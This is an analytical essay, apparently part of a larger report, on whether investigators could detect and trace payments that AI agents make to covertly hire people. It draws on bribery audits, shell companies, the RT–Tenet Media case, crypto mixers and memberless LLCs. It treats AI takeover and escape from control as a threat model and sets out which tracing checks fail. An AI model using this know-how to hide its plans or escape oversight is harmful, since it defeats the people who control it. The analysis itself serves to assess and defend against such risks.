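Companies that discovered their own bribes most often did so through an internal audit, according to Brink News' *Detecting Bribery of Foreign Officials*. Ledgers therefore exposed many of these payments once someone inside the company read them. An auditor can ask what a consultant did for his fee and whom he met, whereas a bank sees only the fee, the consultant's name and perhaps an invoice.

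This weakens the sceptic's case about detection. If tips expose more hidden payments than monitoring does, detection depends more on how many people know something than on how many records exist. Persuasion also leaves people who know something. A woman who delivers a package as a favour can become suspicious and call the police just as easily as one who does it for $25. Payment is still easier to trace after the call, because the police can follow the fee.

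A paid worker might even be less likely to call, because calling would put her income at risk. But if the errand was legal, she has less to hide than someone who took a bribe. The ACFE cases suggest that having somewhere to report also helps. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a hotline or similar channel and 17 months in those without one, although organisations with hotlines probably differ in other ways. A marketplace could give its workers such a channel cheaply, and they could also use it to report suspicions about unpaid favours, which a payment rule would miss.

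An operation can also use AI agents to keep the books and deal with suppliers, leaving fewer employees to send the tips that expose many workplace frauds.

### Whether late discovery is soon enough

Investigators can still find a payment that the software missed, because US rules generally require banks to keep their records for five years. Heavy penalties also give banks a reason to comply. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. Its offences included failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, so the case also shows that a large bank can neglect its monitoring for years before anyone punishes it.

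Once investigators have a name, they can search widely. US law lets them ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with a person reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigators sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects to nearly 14,000 institutions and got back 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. The standard search covers accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six months, so for anything older they need a court order or subpoena to a particular bank. In a covert operation, they may not have a name to search for.

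Whether discovery comes in time depends on how long the operation takes. In the ACFE data, a third of the frauds came to light within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. If hidden hiring came to light at the same pace, investigators would discover a three-month operation only after it had ended in at least two cases out of three, not counting operations that nobody ever discovers. The comparison is rough. Colleagues can notice a fraud at work, which should make it easier to discover, but a sudden burst of odd errands might attract attention sooner than a padded expense claim.

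The reporting rules are also slow. If an AI agent posted its jobs on Monday and achieved its goal by Friday, it would finish weeks before a bank had to file a report, even if the bank noticed the first payment immediately. OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations* reports that Rob Wainwright, then the head of Europol, called the authorities' response "simply too slow" for money that moves around the world almost instantly.

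Late discovery is more useful against an operation that builds up slowly. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario need human allies to rent servers and hold a site, and each month's rent is another payment that somebody might question. Even a successful plot can expose accounts that its controller meant to use again.

The threat of being found out years later also deters people. In the 26 years to the end of 2024, the countries in the OECD's anti-bribery convention sanctioned at least 752 individuals for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). That is about 29 a year, and sixteen of the countries had not reported any sanctions, but the risk may still deter a businessman with a career to lose. An AI system that expects to be beyond anyone's control within a few months has much less reason to worry about an audit in five years, though the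 people who lend it their names and bank accounts would still have to worry.

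## Tracing a payment through shell companies

Investigators who do have a name may find that it belongs to a company. Even a shell company can open an account, sign a contract and pay a worker. To find out who controls it, investigators can consult the company register, the register of owners, the company's bank, the firm that set the company up, and the authorities of the country where it is based. They would usually go in roughly that order, from easiest to consult to hardest.

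### What the registers show

Company registers are often free to search. They give a company's name, date of formation, address and usually some of its officers. The address may belong to an agent who provides it to many other companies, and a director may be a nominee, who lends his name and follows someone else's instructions. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that these registers traditionally recorded at best the legal owner, who could also be a nominee.

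Ownership registers are supposed to name a company's beneficial owner, but they rely on the company itself to report who that is. A beneficial owner is usually someone who holds at least about a quarter of the shares or votes, or who controls the company in some other way.

The United States created a register of companies' beneficial owners but has now largely dismantled it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US from reporting their owners. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US owners had already reported. According to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed*, the exemption also covers US companies with foreign owners. Foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report,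 but only their non-US owners.

The Act remains law. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that a later administration could bring the duty back, and that a federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. If the duty returned, US companies would have to file again because the old entries would be gone.

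Britain has moved in the other direction. Its ownership register has been public since 2016, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues mention a listed owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to verify their identity with Companies House, which runs the register, or with an authorised agent. The transition period for people already on the register ends in November 2026.

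EU countries had to keep their ownership registers open to everyone until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that general access interfered too much with owners' privacy. Police and financial intelligence units kept their access, so the ruling mainly affected journalists and other outsiders, who might have noticed something suspicious before the police had a reason to look. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, and requires the registers to check their entries. Member states had until July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. A regulation that sets common rules on who counts as an owner applies from July 2027.

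An identity check shows that the person on the register exists, which would rule out an invented person like Mr Christ, but it doesn't show that this person makes the company's decisions. A nominee with a valid passport passes the check, and so would the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario, who hold property in their own names for AI systems.

### What the bank and the formation agent know

The bank's file usually contains more information than a register. It includes copies of identity documents, the names of the people who can move the money, the customer's description of his business, and every payment in and out. But the full file is at the payer's bank, which may be abroad. The recipient's bank sees only the payer's name and account, the amount and a short reference. If the payment is in dollars and comes from abroad, a US correspondent bank often passes it on for a foreign bank. The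 correspondent bank also keeps a record of the transfer, although the payer isn't its customer.

The firm that formed the company may know who asked for it. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, the team sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. The emails asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. If a reply didn't mention documents, they asked again.

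The team invented 21 customers and randomly varied their nationality and how risky they looked. Some resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, and partially if it accepted an uncertified one.

The 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues counts 7,146 approaches in this first round, of which 2,781 received a reply. It also reports a second round from 2020–21, with about 5,400 approaches. Converted into shares of the replies, the results are:

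| The firm's reply | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 25% | 14% |
| Asked for identification, but not certified | 26% | 23% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |
| Refused the customer | 27% | 37% |

Only a quarter of the replies in the first round asked for proper identification, and almost as many asked for none. A firm that never asked who its customer was has no identity records to give the police. The firms also treated suspicious customers about the same as harmless ones. A related experiment asked banks to open accounts for shell companies and found the same indifference to risk.

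It seems safer to say that compliance did not improve by the second round than to say it may have got worse, as the paper suggests. The share of replies that either refused the customer or asked for certified documents was 52% in the first round and 51% in the second. The list of firms had also changed, and the paper is preliminary. For the company and bank emails combined, the paper gives the share of approaches that met with no demand for identification as 4% in its text but 7.3% in its table.

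Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in the offshore centres that rich countries criticise. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries were less compliant. The US result depends on whether unanswered approaches are counted. About 41% of US firms' replies asked for no identification, but 78% of the approaches there received no reply. Replies that asked for no identification made up 9% of all US approaches, close to the worldwide average.

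The share of all approaches that succeed matters more to someone determined to get an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues calculate that getting one would have taken about 11 approaches on average in the first round and 10 in the second. Having to write ten emails would deter few people and certainly wouldn't deter an AI agent.

These numbers may not reflect what firms do in practice, because the experiment recorded what they wrote in emails, and some might have asked for a passport before forming a company. The numbers may also be out of date, since the second round ended in 2021, before Britain began to verify identities. Stricter laws seem to help a little. The 2022 paper compares the laws of about twenty jurisdictions with how their firms behaved in the first round and describes the relationship as relatively strong, but the laws account for only 17% of the variation.

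### Asking another country

If the bank and the formation agent are abroad, the investigator needs help from the authorities there. Financial intelligence units can quickly request information from each other, as the Swiss unit did in the gas pipeline case, but the answer can often be used only as a lead. To get evidence that a court will accept, prosecutors normally have to make a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months or years.

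The other country may also refuse. Many countries help only if the conduct would be a crime under their own law. Paying a stranger to run an errand normally isn't one, so an investigator who merely suspects a hidden employer may have no crime to name in her request. If the foreign file lists a second company in a third country, she has to start again there.

### Russian money in Tennessee

*United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment made public on 4 September 2024, shows how these sources work together. Prosecutors allege that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, secretly paid for and directed a Tennessee company that published political videos. The indictment doesn't name the company, but it is Tenet Media, which the Canadian commentator Lauren Chen ran with her husband, Liam Donovan. Prosecutors charged Kalashnikov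 and Afanasyeva, who worked for RT, with conspiring to launder money and to break the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register. No court has tested the allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Chen or Donovan, and Chen says the allegations are untrue.

According to the indictment, the paying company kept changing. A draft contract from January 2023 named a Hungarian company as the client. The next month, an $8,000 payment came from a Czech company whose website offered car parts. The final contract, in June, was with a British company that had no website.

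The large payments began in October 2023. Over about ten months, Tenet's US account received about 30 transfers, worth $9.7 million in total, from seven companies, none of which was the British company. Three of the seven shared an address in Istanbul, three were in the United Arab Emirates, and one was in Mauritius. Many of the transfers were labelled as payments for electronics, including one for $318,800 with an iPhone listed in its reference.

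Tenet passed about $8.7 million to the production companies of three commentators. One contract provided $400,000 a month for four videos a week, and a second provided $100,000 per video. The founders also invoiced more than $760,000 for their own fees and commissions.

These transfers were much easier to notice than a courier's $25. They averaged more than $320,000, made up nearly 90% of the money paid into the account, and went to a video company, supposedly for telephones. Yet they continued for most of a year. The indictment doesn't reveal whether a bank reported them or how the investigation began.

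The videos contained little evidence of Russian funding. Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers*, conclude that Russia picked people who were already pro-Russian or divisive and gave them more money. A viewer who knew these influencers' earlier work would have had little reason to suspect a new sponsor.

An ownership register would not have helped much either. Tenet's entry would presumably have named its founders, who ran the company. Because they had formed it before 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act gave them until January 2025 to report, four months after the indictment. The seven companies that sent the money would have had to report only if they had registered to do business in the US.

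### What the recipients knew

*The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that all the commentators say they did not know where the money came from. The indictment supports two of them, describing them as deceived. They were told that the investor was Eduard Grigoriann, a wealthy banker who prosecutors say never existed.

One commentator repeatedly asked for information about Grigoriann and eventually received a one-page profile. He objected to the profile's mention of "social justice", apparently because it sounded too liberal, but he signed. Benny Johnson, another of the commentators, said in a statement quoted by The Post Millennial that his lawyers had negotiated "a standard, arms length deal". If people with lawyers and six-figure monthly fees didn't find out who was paying them, a courier is unlikely to find out either.

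The founders probably knew more, if the messages in the indictment are genuine. In private they called their investors "the Russians", the name they had used for RT when they worked for it openly in 2021. The supposed outside editors wanted a producer at Tenet to post a video of an American commentator admiring a Russian supermarket. He complained that it felt like "overt shilling", but agreed to post it. Nothing in the indictment suggests that he or anyone else at the company went to the authorities.

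### How investigators got to Moscow

In the published evidence, the money trail ends at the seven companies. The US Department of Justice doesn't say who owned them or how RT's money reached them. Prosecutors may have had foreign bank files that they left out, since an indictment needn't contain all the evidence. But the evidence they published to connect Tenet with Moscow is mostly messages and login records.

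Someone logged in to a Discord account in Kalashnikov's name about 38 times from a Moscow internet address that also appeared in the login records of his personal Gmail account. An editor who called herself Helena Shudra had registered with an email address that combined parts of Afanasyeva's name with her birth year. "Grigoriann" and one of his supposed representatives repeatedly used the same internet address at about the same time.

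The supposed banker also arrived an hour early for a video call set for 5 p.m. Paris time. It was almost 5 p.m. in Moscow. Two minutes later he searched Google for the time in Paris.

The people behind the personas were careless. Better tradecraft would have left fewer of these clues, so the case is a poor guide to how often investigators can trace a careful controller. It also weakens the idea that payment is easier to trace because it leaves financial records, since a controller who only persuaded people would still have to send messages.

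The payments still helped the prosecutors show how large the operation was. The mismatch between the contract, the payers and the payment references is also good evidence that someone wanted to hide the source of the money. Every transfer passed through a correspondent bank in Manhattan, which helped New York prosecutors bring the case. If RT had persuaded the commentators to make the videos without paying them, there would have been no money-laundering charge.

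### What became of the case

The indictment came about 21 months after the first contact with the investor's supposed representatives, in December 2022. By then Tenet had published nearly 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. Twenty-one months is slow, but not unusually so compared with the workplace frauds in the ACFE survey, which typically lasted a year.

The operation stopped almost at once. FBI agents searched the founders' home on the day the indictment became public and froze the couple's bank accounts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026). YouTube removed Tenet's channel.

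The prosecution has since stalled. The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet* reported in late 2025 that the case was still open and the two defendants still at large, and Columbia Journalism Review described the case as "in paralysis" in June 2026. The defendants are probably in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens. Chen and Donovan left the US and returned in December 2025 with the State Department's help. Chen says prosecutors closed their investigation of her and Tenet, in a statement reproduced in Fandom Pulse's *Culture Commentator Lauren Chen Accuses Biden Administration & US Government*, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

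Canada had imposed sanctions on RT, and some of the money went to a Canadian account. St. Denis asked the Canadian police whether they were investigating, but they did not reply.

Tracing also depends on whether a government wants to do it. Early in 2025 the new US administration closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which looked for operations like this one. Banks would record a similar scheme just as completely today, but fewer people would be looking for it.

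### What a shell changes

A payment through a shell company still leaves a record, but under a name the recipient's bank doesn't recognize, and the records that identify the payer may be in another country. A shell company therefore hinders tracing more than detection.

Using several companies can help the investigator, because she needs only one of them to lead somewhere. If each of n companies has an independent chance q of revealing the controller, then

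chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With seven companies and a one-in-five chance for each, this comes to 79%. That is too high for a case like Tenet's, since three of the companies shared an address and perhaps a formation agent. If the outcome were always the same for every company in a given country, there would be only three independent chances, and the result would be 49%. These inputs are invented, and if a foreign authority never answered, the chance for companies in its country would be zero.

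Shells can also make a payment easier to notice. A direct transfer from RT would have revealed the source, but a payment to an American video producer from a Turkish company with no obvious reason to make it was also odd, and the false references made it odder. Someone at the bank could have asked Tenet why it was selling iPhones. A small payment with a plausible explanation would not prompt such a question, and the shell would then protect the payer from both detection and tracing.

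Investigators can sometimes stop an operation without reaching its controller. Tenet closed because US authorities could search a house in Nashville and freeze domestic accounts, which they could have done without proving who owned a company in Dubai. But a controller abroad can pay new proxies after losing the old ones, and stopping Tenet did not stop RT, whose editor-in-chief had boasted of "an entire empire of covert projects".

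## Tracing a payment through cryptocurrency and mixers

RT's dollars reached Tenet through a bank in Manhattan, and investigators could demand that bank's records. A controller who wants to avoid banks can pay in cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can download and nobody can alter unnoticed. For each transfer, the ledger shows the time, the amount and the sending and receiving addresses (strings of characters that work like account numbers), but not who owns the addresses.

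This makes parts of an investigation easier than with shell companies. Investigators can follow money from one address to the next without a subpoena or help from another country, even ten years later. If a recruit shows the police the address that paid her, they can look up every other address it has paid and may find the other recruits. The sent email folder of someone who recruits by persuasion would be just as useful, but only the account's owner and the email provider can open it.

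### Grouping addresses and naming them

One person can have thousands of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones have the same owner. In Bitcoin, the best clue is that a wallet often has to combine several sums its owner received earlier to make a larger payment. Spending from an address takes a private key, a kind of password, so if a transaction spends from five addresses at once, the same person or firm probably controls all five. If a later transaction spends from one of the five and a sixth, analysts add the sixth to the group.

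Analysts also look for the change from a payment. A Bitcoin wallet must spend each sum it receives in full, so a woman who received 1 bitcoin and owes a seller 0.3 sends him 0.3 and sends about 0.7 back to herself, usually at a new address. An analyst who can tell which amount is the change can add that address to the group of addresses linked to her and keep following her money.

Investigators have to get names from outside the ledger. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn which addresses each of them used. Once they recognised one address in a group, they could name the owner of the whole group, and this let them identify a large part of the active Bitcoin economy. Most of the names belonged to businesses, but they also help police find individuals. If a suspect's coins arrive at an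 exchange, the police know which firm to ask for the customer's name.

Harrigan and Fretter (2016) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* that such simple rules work so well partly because people habitually reuse addresses. The method therefore works less well on people who don't have that habit.

Some of the rules are also much less accurate than others. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested rules for identifying change addresses on transactions where the right answer was known. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two if each test transaction had one change address and one other address.

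| Rule for spotting the change | Change addresses found | Other addresses wrongly picked | Share of the rule's picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other amount is a round number | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| The next transaction has the same "locktime" setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The next transaction pays out to the same number of addresses | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31% |

None of the rules finds even half of the change addresses. Errors also add up along a trail. If an analyst has to identify the change correctly ten times in a row, and her errors are independent, her chance of reaching the end is 90% with a rule that errs on 1% of its picks and about 2% with one that errs on 31%. In practice, analysts combine several clues and wouldn't use the worst rule alone. But a single wrong link can merge two unrelated groups of addresses, and then every name attached to one also seems to belong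 to the other.

The commercial tracing firms that police rely on have published less about their errors. In the case against Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog, the head of investigations at the tracing firm Chainalysis testified in 2023 that she knew of no scientific evidence for the accuracy of its software. A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough for a jury to hear, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, but the ruling doesn't establish how often the software is wrong.

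### What a mixer removes

A mixer breaks the trail between two addresses. Tornado Cash, the best known, is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that run several pools, each of which accepts only one amount, such as 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency). A depositor gets a secret code, and whoever has the code can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. A cryptographic proof shows that the withdrawal matches an earlier deposit without revealing which one. All the deposits and withdrawals remain on the ledger, but nothing there links a withdrawal to its deposit, and the amounts don't help because they are all the same within a pool.

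Suppose a worker's fee came out of a pool with 1,000 deposits that it could match. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Suppose the investigator then finds timing evidence, for example that the payer seems to withdraw within a day of depositing, and this leaves 20 candidates. In general,

chance that a guess is right = chance that the true deposit is on the shortlist ÷ number of deposits on the shortlist

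If the true deposit is certain to be among the 20 deposits and all are equally likely, a guess is right 5% of the time. If the timing evidence wrongly rules out the true deposit in one case out of five, this falls to 4%.

A 5% chance is a useful lead, even though no court would convict anyone on it. The police can look into 20 depositors but not easily into 1,000, and some of the 20 probably bought their ether at an exchange, which can tell the police who they are.

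A second payment to the same worker would help far more. Suppose the same address funded both payments, and each payment again has 20 candidates among 1,000 depositing addresses. On average, only about 0.4 wrong addresses would appear on both lists by chance (19 × 19 ÷ 999). If the investigator picked at random from the addresses on both lists, she would be right about 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, and regular users of the pool would appear on both lists more often than chance suggests. Still, a weekly wage is easier to trace through a mixer than a single fee, because each additional payment can rule out more addresses.

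### How often researchers have matched mixed money

*Tutela* (2022) describes a free tool for checking how private an Ethereum user's transactions are. The tool relies on the same kind of repetition. If an address has withdrawn twice from one pool, five times from a second and once from a third, the tool looks for an address that has made exactly the same number of deposits into each. To limit false matches, it requires the deposits to fall within 24 hours of each other, and the withdrawals likewise. It also ignores addresses that used only one pool or made fewer than three Tornado Cash transactions, so a worker's single fee would not qualify for this test.

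The highest match rates come from *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025), which applied three rules to pools on several blockchains. In Ethereum's 0.1 ether pool, the rules matched more than 60% of withdrawals to a deposit. In a Polygon pool for much larger amounts, only one rule produced any matches, and it matched 38.7% of withdrawals. On Ethereum, the most productive rule looked for reused addresses, which means many of these users had done little to hide.

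The 60% is the best result for any pool, and a match may be wrong. Only a mixer's users know which deposit belongs to which withdrawal, so researchers have no complete list of correct matches to check against. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) built its test set from users whose deposits and withdrawals could already be linked, for instance by a direct transfer between the two addresses or by the fee they offered for processing. A method that does well on these users may do worse on more careful ones. The study also found that matching became harder as the number of active deposits grew.

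Mixers probably fail to protect many of their users, mainly careless ones. There is no good estimate of how often investigators could trace a careful payer. An AI agent might be more careful than a person, but it might also repeat its own patterns, and nobody seems to have tested this.

### Bitfinex and Bybit

In August 2016 a hacker took 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, worth about $72 million at the time. Over the next five years, about 25,000 of them left the thief's wallet in small amounts and went through a dark-web market, mixers, other cryptocurrencies and exchange accounts, some under false names. The rest stayed in the wallet, where anyone could see them.

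Investigators made their breakthrough by following the coins that had moved. According to prosecutors, some of the money paid for a $500 Walmart gift card, and someone spent part of the card's value through an account in the name of Heather Morgan, a New York entrepreneur. Investigators got a warrant to search the online storage of her husband, Ilya Lichtenstein, and found a file with the wallet's private keys. In February 2022 they arrested the couple and seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, which was almost four fifths of what the hacker had taken. Lichtenstein admitted the hack and received a five-year sentence in 2024.

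The investigation took five and a half years and depended in the end on a shop account and a cloud folder. The recovery rate also overstates how well the tracing worked, because most of the recovered coins had never moved. Still, persistence succeeded in this case because the ledger was as complete in 2022 as it had been in 2016, whereas a bank could have thrown its records away after five years.

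In the Bybit theft, by contrast, investigators quickly identified the thieves but little of the money was recovered. On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange. Five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean group the FBI calls TraderTraitor. By then the group had spread the money over thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

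In early March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 77% of the money was still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% was frozen. By his count, the traceable share had fallen to 68.6% by 21 April, while 27.6% had gone dark, much of it through mixers, and 3.8%, less than $60 million, was frozen. "Traceable" here means that analysts could identify the addresses the money had reached, not that anyone could recover it.

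Even a complete trail can mislead investigators about who controls the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, says in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. People who follow the transfers afterwards may mistake the launderers for North Korea. The ledger also wouldn't show it if a controller gave a wallet's keys to an ally.

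### Why a theft is easier to follow than a wage

TraderTraitor stole again on 29 October 2026, taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. Two tracing firms blamed the group within a day. Two days after the theft, the FBI published 628 addresses and asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions linked to them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

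All of this was possible because Binance knew what it had lost, when, and to which addresses. Analysts could work forwards from those addresses, and every exchange had a reason to watch for the money. A courier's fee, like a bribe, usually has no victim to complain, so there is no list of addresses to block. If somebody points an investigator to one worker's wallet, she has to work backwards from it. Without a tip, she would have to pick the fee out of millions of small transfers, and she would face as many false alarms as a bank does.

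The Binance thieves were hard to keep up with even though everyone was watching. Greig reports that the tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic warned that a wallet can pass an exchange's check and receive stolen money a few hours later. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought the thieves had automated the process under human oversight rather than given it to an AI agent. Ordinary scripts can apparently already move money faster than people can block it, so a controller wouldn't need advanced AI to move the money.

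If the payer bought his cryptocurrency at an exchange and sent it straight to the worker, an investigator can trace the wage back in one step to a firm that has checked the payer's identity. Most people who pay in cryptocurrency for innocent reasons probably do this. A payer who uses a mixer for a $25 errand makes the fee harder to trace but also more conspicuous, because an exchange can see that the money came out of a mixer even if it can't see who put it in.

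### Where names return

Companies that issue stablecoins, which are dollar-linked coins such as USDC, can block any wallet that holds them. In the Binance case, Tether froze $971 million of its coin 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Issuers eventually froze about $2.67 billion, or 42% of the total stolen, according to TRM Labs figures in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. That is more than ten times the share frozen after the Bybit theft, probably in large part because the Bybit hackers took ether, which no issuer can freeze.

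Ether and bitcoin have no issuer who could freeze them, and the thieves still had about $2.4 billion in these two currencies after the first freezes. More than three weeks later, $2.35 billion was in wallets that Elliptic linked to the attack, and another $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). A coinjoin combines several people's payments into one transaction, so investigators can't assume that addresses spending together have the same owner. The frozen money may not have gone back to Binance, which has not confirmed how much it received.

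Issuers could also stop a covert payroll by freezing its funds, since RentAHuman's clients can pay in USDC and several payment systems for AI agents use stablecoins. An issuer has to know which wallet to block, though. Tether acted within minutes because a $6 billion theft was in progress, but it would have no reason to look at a wallet that paid a few couriers.

Exchanges also link cryptocurrency to names, because they must carry out know-your-customer checks on people who change it into ordinary money. But an exchange may still not notice suspicious payments. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Binance address the US Treasury linked to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel had received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase, a large American exchange. Both exchanges could have asked their customers about the money.

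Denton expects these exchange points to limit what AI agents can do with cryptocurrency. They do limit thieves, who have to cash out to spend the money in the ordinary economy. But someone who pays workers never has to cash out. The worker needs dollars for her rent, so she goes to the exchange, shows her passport and sells the coins. On RentAHuman she doesn't have to do that, because Stripe handles her payout. Either way, the identity check reveals the name of the worker, whom the police could probably have found anyway.

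He does have to get the cryptocurrency from somewhere. If he bought it, an exchange may know who he is, or at least whose identity he used. But an AI agent that earned USDC by selling software or trading wouldn't have needed to buy any, and might never have passed an identity check. Only its customers would have dealt with it, and they might know it only by an address.

The worker's side can help investigators because the exchange's file connects a real person to the address that paid her. If she did several jobs for the same client, the file also shows repeated payments, which make it easier to trace money through a mixer. Having to convert cryptocurrency into money for rent may also deter some recruits. Selling $25 of it takes an account, an identity check and a fee, and many people would rather be paid in dollars.

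Since the end of 2024, crypto firms in the EU have had to send names with transfers of any size. US firms generally have to pass on the sender's details only for transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers, but they withdrew the plan on 6 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026). Even the $250 threshold would have left out a typical RentAHuman fee. Neither the EU nor the US rules apply when one private wallet pays another directly.

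### The law on mixers in late 2026

Using a mixer is not in itself a crime in the United States. The Treasury made it illegal for Americans to use one mixer, Tornado Cash, by sanctioning it in 2022. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can own or change are not property it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

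A year later it advised Congress against new restrictions on mixers that never take control of their users' money, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule*. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have treated international mixing as a money-laundering concern. The proposal would have required banks and other firms to report mixing transactions with the wallet and internet addresses involved, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026). These reports could have helped to trace a covert payer, because an internet address can lead to a person even if the ledger can't.

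Critics reasonably objected that the proposal defined mixing so broadly that it covered ordinary privacy measures, such as using an address only once. If reports on harmless users had far outnumbered those on criminals, FinCEN would have collected more reports that nobody reads. FinCEN still thinks that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations. On the same day, it dropped a 2020 proposal that would have made banks identify the owner of any private wallet that a customer dealt with in a transaction above $3,000. Neither proposal had taken effect, so firms' duties remain the same.

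Prosecutors have continued to pursue people who build mixers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Prosecutors say he knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion, and they asked for a retrial on those two charges to be held in October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

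Storm asked the judge to throw out the case. His lawyers argued that maintaining a legal service for ordinary people doesn't make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it, and prosecutors replied that he had profited from them. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that the judge heard both sides in April 2026 without ruling. Two developers of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin mixing service, were sentenced to four and five years in prison in November 2025 after pleading guilty to a similar licensing charge.

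The EU is stricter with crypto firms. From July 2027, its new anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid them to keep anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide users' transactions. Exchanges that follow these rules will know more about their customers. But Tornado Cash's pools have no operator, so there is nobody a court could order to hand over the records of a withdrawal.

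## Judging a business that AI agents run

Shell companies and mixers hide who is paying, which can itself look odd, so the strongest reply to the sceptic is a firm that operates openly. Suppose AI agents run a small company that translates documents and delivers the originals by hand. It has real customers, files its taxes, and pays its couriers by bank transfer with a payslip. One week a courier delivers an envelope that is part of a hidden plan. An auditor who picked out that delivery would find a genuine order, worker, fee and receipt.

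A company's books record what it paid, to whom and for which service, but not why anyone wanted the service. An investigator could use the records to trace payments to this company, but they would give her no reason to start looking. The company's income is legitimate, so it has nothing to launder. If the agents split a plan into individually harmless errands, these would be mixed in with hundreds that real customers had ordered.

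This reply depends on such a firm being possible, but not on secrecy. Somebody has to own the company or at least sign for it, and the agents have to keep it open without doing anything that gets the police involved.

### Companies without human members

An AI system can't own property or make a contract in its own name, but a company can do both. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from 2014 and 2015 that American law already lets software act through a company with no people in it. He uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves:

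1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the decisions of a particular piece of software.
3. She gives the company the software and some money.
4. She leaves, under a clause that keeps the company going without members.

The fourth step is the weak one because a model statute that many US states have followed dissolves an LLC once it has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Where the agreement can't override it, he suggests using two LLCs, each the only member of the other.

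Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, largely accepts the construction in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and finds it alarming. Nobody can imprison such a company, and it could copy itself or move to another jurisdiction. He expects these companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. He also doubts that lawmakers would stop them, because states compete for the fees companies pay and gain little by asking who controls them.

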